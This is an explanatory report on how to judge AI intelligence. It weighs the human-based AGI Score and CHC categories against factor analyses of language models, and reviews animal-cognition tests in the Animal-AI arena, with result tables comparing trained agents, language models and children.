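Aguilera Briones raises the same issue for the AGI Score in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. His audit gives the CHC-based definition the highest mark for how easily evaluators can turn it into a test with an agreed outcome. But he adds that a century of standardisation on people makes the procedure repeatable without establishing construct validity or measurement invariance for machines. Evaluators would still have to show that the adapted items measure the same property, that scores mean the same for systems with different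 designs, and that memory, tools and prompts are comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such evidence.

A defender of the tests can reply that people also reach the same score in different ways. Some people solve rotation puzzles by turning the shape in their mind and others by comparing its features one by one, yet psychologists give both the same marks. An employer may care only whether arithmetic answers are right, but the process matters when someone uses the score to predict something else. A person who can repeat eight digits backwards will probably also cope with a long set of spoken instructions, because both tasks draw on the same limited memory. Evaluators would have to check whether a model's success on the first task also predicts success on the second.

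### How scores go together among AI systems

CHC theory groups tests by how people's scores correlate. If scores correlate differently among AI systems, its groups may be a poor way to sort the systems' abilities. Several researchers have looked for human-like groups by running factor analyses with language models in place of people.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for CHC abilities directly. They assigned 12 tests to four of them: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge. Across 591 distinctly named models, they found a strong general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The average loading was 0.81, and a mathematics test had the highest, 0.96.

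Ilić and Gignac did not find the four CHC abilities in an interpretable form beneath the general factor. They did find a weaker factor that combined domain-specific knowledge with reading and writing. Its average loading was 0.50, so it accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in those tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. That share is slightly more than the highest Kyllonen gives for *g* in people.

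An earlier study led by Burnell found several factors, but they did not match psychologists' labels for the tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a cognitive scientist had labelled each of 34 tasks with the ability it required. The factor the researchers named "comprehension" included tasks labelled as comprehension, domain knowledge, common sense and deductive reasoning.

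These studies give more support to general ability in language models than to CHC's broad abilities. But the general factor may largely reflect model size. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac, among others, for the finding that models' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. If a sample includes both tiny and enormous models, the enormous ones will do better on nearly everything. Testing six-year-olds together with adults would produce a similar result, even if memory and reasoning were separate within each age group.

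The samples are also less varied than they seem. Many public models are modified copies of a few base models, so a sample of 591 models contains fewer than 591 independent systems. The pattern may not last, since Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks found a much weaker main dimension after reasoning models arrived.

The choice of tests also limits the results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the single factor both as evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Most of the benchmarks in these studies are text questions, and none test hearing, reaction time or memory after a week. An analysis without memory tests could not find the gap between GPT-5's mathematical ability and its long-term memory. The factor studies therefore give evaluators no reason to drop the domains where models are weakest.

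### The case for a human yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues use human abilities because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". The abilities on a list based on people are at least known to be enough, together, for general intelligence. An evaluator who started from machines would have to decide which machine abilities matter for generality, without an agreed example to check the answer against.

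François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that nobody can measure intelligence without first choosing a range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess today. He regards human intelligence as highly specialised and accepts that very different kinds could exist and be valuable, but he concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

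Chollet was arguing against researchers who wanted one absolute scale for all intelligence. The best-known proposal is Legg and Hutter's formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the system can expect to earn in an environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about one in a million.

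The formula avoids any comparison with people, but nobody can use it directly because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for calculating K. It also gives very little weight to complicated environments. One with offices, traffic and conversations in French would need a long program, so skill in it would hardly affect the total. Shane Legg has since co-authored Google DeepMind's taxonomy, which uses people as its standard.

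Chollet's argument is a good reason to test AI on human tasks but a weaker one to use CHC categories. He would also want to know how efficiently a system learns new skills, whereas CHC theory sorts the skills that people already show on tests. Evaluators could accept his case for comparing AI with humans and still disagree about whether to divide intelligence into ten domains.

A more modest defence treats the taxonomy as a checklist for making sure that a battery covers memory and hearing as well as mathematics, without claiming that its headings name parts of a machine. The equal weights in the AGI Score suit a checklist because they do not use human factor loadings, though Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for breadth, not because they doubted that human correlations apply to machines. But they also write that they investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities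 that humans have", and a checklist cannot support claims about which abilities a system has.

### Which arguments matter for which use

Reynolds distinguishes four roles for a score based on a taxonomy: describing results, measuring a capability, predicting performance elsewhere, and helping someone make a decision. He insists that evidence for one role does not justify the next. The table applies his distinction to the AGI Score and adds the most important arguments about each role.

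| Role | Example claim | Evidence needed | Arguments that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | GPT-5 earned 7 of 10 points for On-the-Spot Reasoning | Sound sampling and correct scoring | Missing categories, if readers think the list is complete |
| Measure | GPT-5 has most of a human's reasoning ability | Suitable content, evidence about how the system reaches its answers, and the expected relations to other tests and outcomes | All four |
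| Predictor | Systems with higher reasoning scores write better legal memos | Results on new tasks of the kind in the claim, from several independent systems | Different processes; unstable correlations; missing categories |
| Decision input | A law firm should use the system | Evidence that the score predicts results, plus the costs, the alternatives and the effects on people | The same as for prediction, if the firm relies on the score |

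Almost none of the objections in this debate undermine the AGI Score when it is read only as a description of performance on a list of tasks. The between-person argument, for example, does not apply to such a description.

Test scores are hard to interpret as a measure of reasoning. Reynolds points out that success across several subjects is consistent with either a general capability or a collection of narrower ones. A model might do well only on short, self-contained questions in a familiar format. Both hypotheses predict the same scores on the test battery but different results outside it, so adding another domain of short questions would not distinguish them. Evaluators would have to change the conditions they suspect matter, for example by making the tasks longer or requiring the system to find the information itself.

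To use the AGI Score as a predictor, researchers would need scores for many systems, along with those systems' results in some practical job. Hendrycks and colleagues have graded only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any job that GPT-5 does better would seem to confirm the score. Testing GPT-5 on a thousand legal questions would not help, because its domain scores would be the same for every question and could not explain which ones it got wrong. New models from the same company would add less evidence than models from different companies, since related models may share strengths and weaknesses for reasons unrelated to the ten domains.

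Someone with a specific decision to make can often do without these inferences. In Reynolds's example, a law firm wants an AI tool to draft memos on employment law. The firm can take a sample of its past requests, have the tool draft the memos, have the firm's lawyers review them, and count the errors that remain. This test works whether or not the tool has fluid reasoning in any human sense. It also spares the firm from relying on how the tool ought to perform. Reynolds cites companies that advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When independent researchers tested products from two large providers, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

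## Using animal cognition tests on AI agents

When people take an intelligence test, the tester explains the task in words and assumes they know that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, can't explain a task to a crow, and they may be testing whether the crow knows that hidden objects still exist. Their tests therefore cover some of the abilities that human tests leave out because nearly every adult has them. Since 2019, researchers in London, Cambridge and Valencia have been turning these tests into a kind of video game for AI systems.

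### Ruling out simpler explanations

Most animals will work for food, so experimenters try to put food where an animal can get it only by using the ability under study. In a radial maze, for example, several corridors lead out from a central area, with food hidden at the end of each. A rat that remembers where it has been won't go back into a corridor it has emptied. But a rat could also find all the food without remembering, by smelling which corridors still had some or by always taking the next corridor to the left.

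Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe how experimenters rule out such explanations. The experimenters remove cues such as smells. They test the same ability with several set-ups that call for different movements, so that an animal can't pass them all with one routine. They often count only an animal's first try at a new set-up, before it can learn the answer by trial and error.

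Experimenters also use control versions of a task, which keep its layout but don't require the ability being tested. If a rat does badly even when it can see which corridors have food, its failure in the ordinary maze isn't evidence of a bad memory, because the rat may be frightened or not hungry.

These precautions follow a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain its behaviour. Morgan's dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog discover the movement by accident and then repeat it with less and less fumbling, but a passer-by who saw only the final result might have thought that Tony understood latches.

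Psychologists still argue about where to draw the line between simple association and real understanding. They can also hold animals to a standard that people don't meet. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) mentions that children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until age 8 to 10. Adults sometimes steer food away from a trap on top of a tube, although nothing could fall up into it. A psychologist who assumed people find these tasks easy would judge a crow that failed them too harshly.

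### The Animal-AI arena and the 2019 competition

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena, 40 units on each side. The agent is a ball one unit wide that can move forwards or backwards and turn. It sees the arena from its own position, and objects fall, collide and slide roughly as they do in reality. Green and yellow balls are food and add points, and a green one also ends the test. Touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the test in failure. Designers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes to reproduce many of the set-ups used with animals.

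Crosby and colleagues built 300 tests, each in three slightly different variants, and divided them into 12 categories. An agent passes a test if it scores above a threshold, which usually requires getting as much food as possible before time runs out.

In 2019, 60 teams spent four months training agents for a competition called the Animal-AI Olympics. The organisers told them which objects the tests would use but kept the tests themselves secret. *Challenge Accepted* (McGill, Beyret and Halina, 2019) explains that animals don't know the tasks in advance either. Teams could build any practice arena they liked, but when they submitted an agent they learned only how many tests it had passed.

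The Animal-AI contest instructions also proposed giving an agent credit for a test only if it passes all three variants. This makes lucky guesses much less useful. An agent that chooses at random between two options will pick the right one half the time, but will do so in all three variants only one time in eight.

The published results count each variant separately. They include a simple hand-coded agent that turns towards food-coloured pixels and away from red ones. The average covers only the entries that beat this agent overall.

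| Category | What the agent has to do | Tests | Hand-coded agent | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | Reach food in simple arenas | 162 | 56.7% | 61.0% | 75.6% |
| Y-mazes | Choose the better of two options | 69 | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
| Detours | Go around a barrier to reach food | 45 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Radial mazes | Search without revisiting places | 54 | 7.4% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
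| Spatial elimination | Work out where food must be from where it is not | 27 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 25.9% |
| Delayed gratification | Leave nearby food and wait for better | 30 | 32.1% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| Support and gravity | Predict where falling food will end up | 27 | 40.7% | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 90 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount | 90 | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
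| Tool use | Use objects to get at food | 126 | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Weak generalisation | Cope with new colours or odd situations | 90 | 26.7% | 35.0% | 54.4% |
| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 90 | 28.9% | 40.5% | 57.8% |

By these figures, the hand-coded agent passed about 28% of the 900 configurations, and the entries that beat it averaged about 35%. A rule for moving towards green and yellow could therefore explain much of their success. Tests of detours, spatial elimination and object permanence are more informative because the rule never works on them.

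Different teams did best in different categories. The Animal-AI Olympics results page lists Trrrrr, an agent by Denys Makoviichuk, as the overall winner, but credits the best Y-maze score, 61 out of 69, to a team called cso. Makoviichuk trained his agent by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, and repeatedly redesigned its practice arenas after watching its mistakes. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, to make it look for ramps. In one later test, it circled on a large ramp instead of searching for hidden food.

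In the support and gravity category, the average entry did worse than the hand-coded agent. Many of the trained agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, probably because most of their practice arenas had food on the ground.

Crosby and colleagues also measured how evenly each agent performed across categories. Among agents with the same average score, they consider those whose scores vary less to be more general. Only the two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, fell on the general side of their dividing line.

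### A detour around a transparent wall

In a common detour task for animals, the food is inside a transparent tube with openings at the ends, and the animal faces the side. It has to move away from the visible food to reach it. Experimenters usually let the animal practise with an opaque tube first, so that it learns where the openings are. If it then bumps into the transparent tube, the likely explanations are that it couldn't hold back the direct movement or that it didn't understand transparent walls.

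The Animal-AI environment includes tests that require detours around transparent and opaque barriers, with simple food-finding tests as controls. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* reports that two agents, Trrrrr and ironbar, beat the average child on the simple food-finding tests. But when a transparent block was in front of the food, both agents crashed into it and kept pushing forwards. Since they could find and reach food in the simple tests, the barrier caused the failure.

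The study also tested transfer to new versions of tasks. With a Y-shaped fence, Trrrrr got the food when the food was inside the Y, but failed when the agent started inside and the food was at the point. Across all 30 agents, the fence results were less clear. Scores on one fence version differed significantly from scores on an earlier Y-shaped barrier (p = 0.03), while the difference for the other version fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). These p-values are too close together to show that the agents treated the two versions differently. Changing the colours of the floor and walls had a much clearer effect on a simple food-finding task, which suggests that the agents had relied partly on irrelevant colours.

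### Children against the competition agents

The same study compared 30 of the competition agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tests. The children got 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well at finding food and choosing the better food, but the children scored higher on the other eight levels, from obstacles to tool use. The agents Trrrrr and ironbar both scored at the 22nd percentile of the children.

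These percentiles depend a good deal on the conditions each group played under. The children had twice as long for each test, could learn from one test to the next, and played at home, where a parent might have helped. The agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from the screen, which may be why the best two agents beat the average child on some tests with the lights off. Experience with video games explained differences between children better than age did.

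Some tests were also much harder in the game than in reality. Human infants can pull a string to bring an object closer at about 42 weeks, but most of the 6- to 10-year-olds failed the game's version. Players in Animal-AI can't pull anything, so to get the food they have to push a large hook while facing away from the food, or reverse into the hook. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a child or an AI system doesn't understand how strings and hooks work. At least six children passed each of the 40 tests, so none was impossible.

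### Food that goes out of sight

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. Chicks only a few days old seem to have it. In one experiment, an object that the chicks had become attached to moved out of sight behind one of two screens, and researchers watched where the chicks looked for it. When one screen was too small to hide the object, a chick that understood the situation would search behind the other.

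Chicks may not need to learn object permanence from experience. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a forum post about a later experiment, describes chicks raised in virtual worlds where hidden objects did not behave as they do in nature. These chicks searched for hidden objects just as other chicks did.

Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment*, built a large set of such tests for AI. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, then used three types of test from it:

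- Cups: a ball drops into one of three walled areas, and the player has to climb the right ramp. The ramps lead in but not out, so the player gets one choice.
- Grid: a ball drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes, and the player has to go down into the right one.
- Rolling ball: a ball rolls from the middle towards one side and disappears behind a wall. Sometimes the lights go out before it has moved nearer to either side. When they come back on, the player has to work out where it went, for example because only one wall is high enough to hide it.

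Each type has a control version in which the ball stays visible. For example, the cups have transparent walls or no walls, and the holes are shallow.

Each type of test also helps catch agents that pass another type by following a simple rule. An agent could pass the cup and grid tests by going to where it last saw the ball, without understanding that the ball still exists. That rule fails on the rolling-ball tests when the lights go out early. An agent that always looked behind the biggest wall would pass many rolling-ball tests, but that rule doesn't help with three equal cups or with holes in the floor. An agent that does well on all three types is probably using neither rule.

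The test-takers included 30 children aged 4 to 7 and agents trained with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3. Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict what will happen next, which one might expect to help with hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues compared them with agents that moved at random and with a hand-coded agent that approaches visible food and goes around walls but remembers nothing. A result had to beat both baselines to count as robust evidence of object permanence. The table shows pass rates for the two baselines, two of the ten trained agents, and the children.

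| Test-taker | Cups: visible | Cups: hidden | Grid: visible | Grid: hidden | Rolling ball: visible | Rolling ball: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13% | 7% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 3% |
| Hand-coded agent without memory | 42% | 11% | 58% | 4% | 68% | 49% |
| Dreamer 3 (practised simple and control tests) | 1% | 0% | 70% | 6% | 41% | 21% |
| Dreamer 4 (also practised hidden-ball tests) | 6% | 7% | 21% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
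| Children | 47% | 61% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 68% |

The grid results for Dreamer 3 are the clearest. The agent did as well as the children when the ball stayed visible, but its pass rate fell from 70% to 6% when the ball was hidden. It could see the holes and steer into them, so its difficulty was with the hidden ball. It failed the cup tests even when it could see the ball, so those results can't be used to judge object permanence.

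The hand-coded agent passed 49% of the hidden rolling-ball tests without memory, presumably because it often came across the ball while going around walls. Without this comparison, Dreamer 4's 25% would look like partial success. The children did about as well with hidden balls as with visible ones, but their 47% is a rough figure because each of them played only one control test with cups and ten with hidden balls.

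Training on more kinds of test sometimes made agents worse at the simplest ones. A Dreamer agent that practised only simple tests passed 80% of them, while Dreamer 3 passed 18%. This looks like catastrophic forgetting. Voudouris and colleagues limit their conclusion to agents trained for 2 to 10 million steps, and agents with much more practice might do better.

### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three language models that can read images, in the arena. They used the same 40 tests as the study of older children and gave each model three attempts per test.

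The models controlled the agent with short commands, such as "Go(5)" to move five steps and "Turn(-90)" to turn left. They could also write down their reasoning before acting. After each set of commands, the model received its remaining points and one picture from the agent's position. It could send up to 30 sets of commands per test, and it kept the earlier pictures and commands from that test in its context window.

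The models passed some tests on the two easiest levels and a few on levels 5, 6 and 8. Children did better on every level, although the ranges overlapped on four of them, and the models never beat the ten best competition agents. A worked example with pictures made no consistent difference on the first three levels, where GPT-4o improved on two and Gemini got worse on two. These small changes may be due to chance, because each model had only 12 attempts per level and one extra pass raised its result by 8 percentage points.

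Some of the failures probably came from the controls. A model that turned 180 degrees got a picture only at the end, so it could turn past food on its right without seeing it. The models also often aimed slightly off, missed the food and had to come back, whereas the children could adjust their direction continuously. The models passed only some of the tests even on the first level, which requires only finding and reaching food, so their failures on harder levels don't by themselves show which ability was missing. Mecattaf and colleagues suggest first training models to steer and then using the more targeted object-permanence tests.

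All three models date from 2024, and later models understand pictures much better, so the results are poor evidence about the models of 2026.

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version of the environment with buttons and food dispensers, and a library that includes more than 12,000 tests of object permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that generate video. Its 150 programs produce scenes with hidden or solid objects, varying the lighting, camera angle and speed while keeping the problem the same. A video model doesn't have to steer anything, which removes one source of error, but a good video doesn't show that an agent could use the same understanding to find something.

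### Strengths and limits of animal tests

Animal tests are most useful for abilities that human tests leave out because nearly all people have them. The AGI Score has one benchmark on whether animated events are physically possible, but no task in which a system must find an object that it saw disappear from view. A home robot that forgot about a child who had walked behind a car could be dangerous, even if it did very well in mathematics.

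Animal-AI doesn't give a percentage of AGI, and its results would be a poor basis for one because it leaves out language, academic knowledge and social understanding, and nobody has tested a representative sample of adults on it. Its tests suit systems that move through a space and see it from one position. A chatbot's result depends heavily on the commands that connect it to the arena. Whether general intelligence needs a body is a separate dispute. The agent in the arena has only a very simple body, but *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) proposes a version whose agent has limbs.

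Starting from animals also removes only some of the human bias. Most research on how animals understand objects bases its concepts and methods on studies of human infants (Cacchione and Rakoczy, 2017). The encyclopedia entry *Object Permanence* adds that the standard infant tasks don't suit many species and that researchers still disagree about the best methods. Tests that suit some animals badly may suit machines even worse. For example, many of the competition agents failed to recognise food in the top half of their view, a problem that a psychologist would hardly think to check for in a rat.

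Psychologists' methods for designing tests may be easier to apply to AI than their list of abilities. A grader using the AGI Score can reword questions to catch memorised answers, but a control version of a test can also show why a model fails. In a control version of FANToM, for example, the character who leaves the conversation in the original would stay and hear everything. If a model gets both versions wrong, it may have trouble following the conversation, but if it gets only the original wrong, it has more likely lost track of what the character knows.
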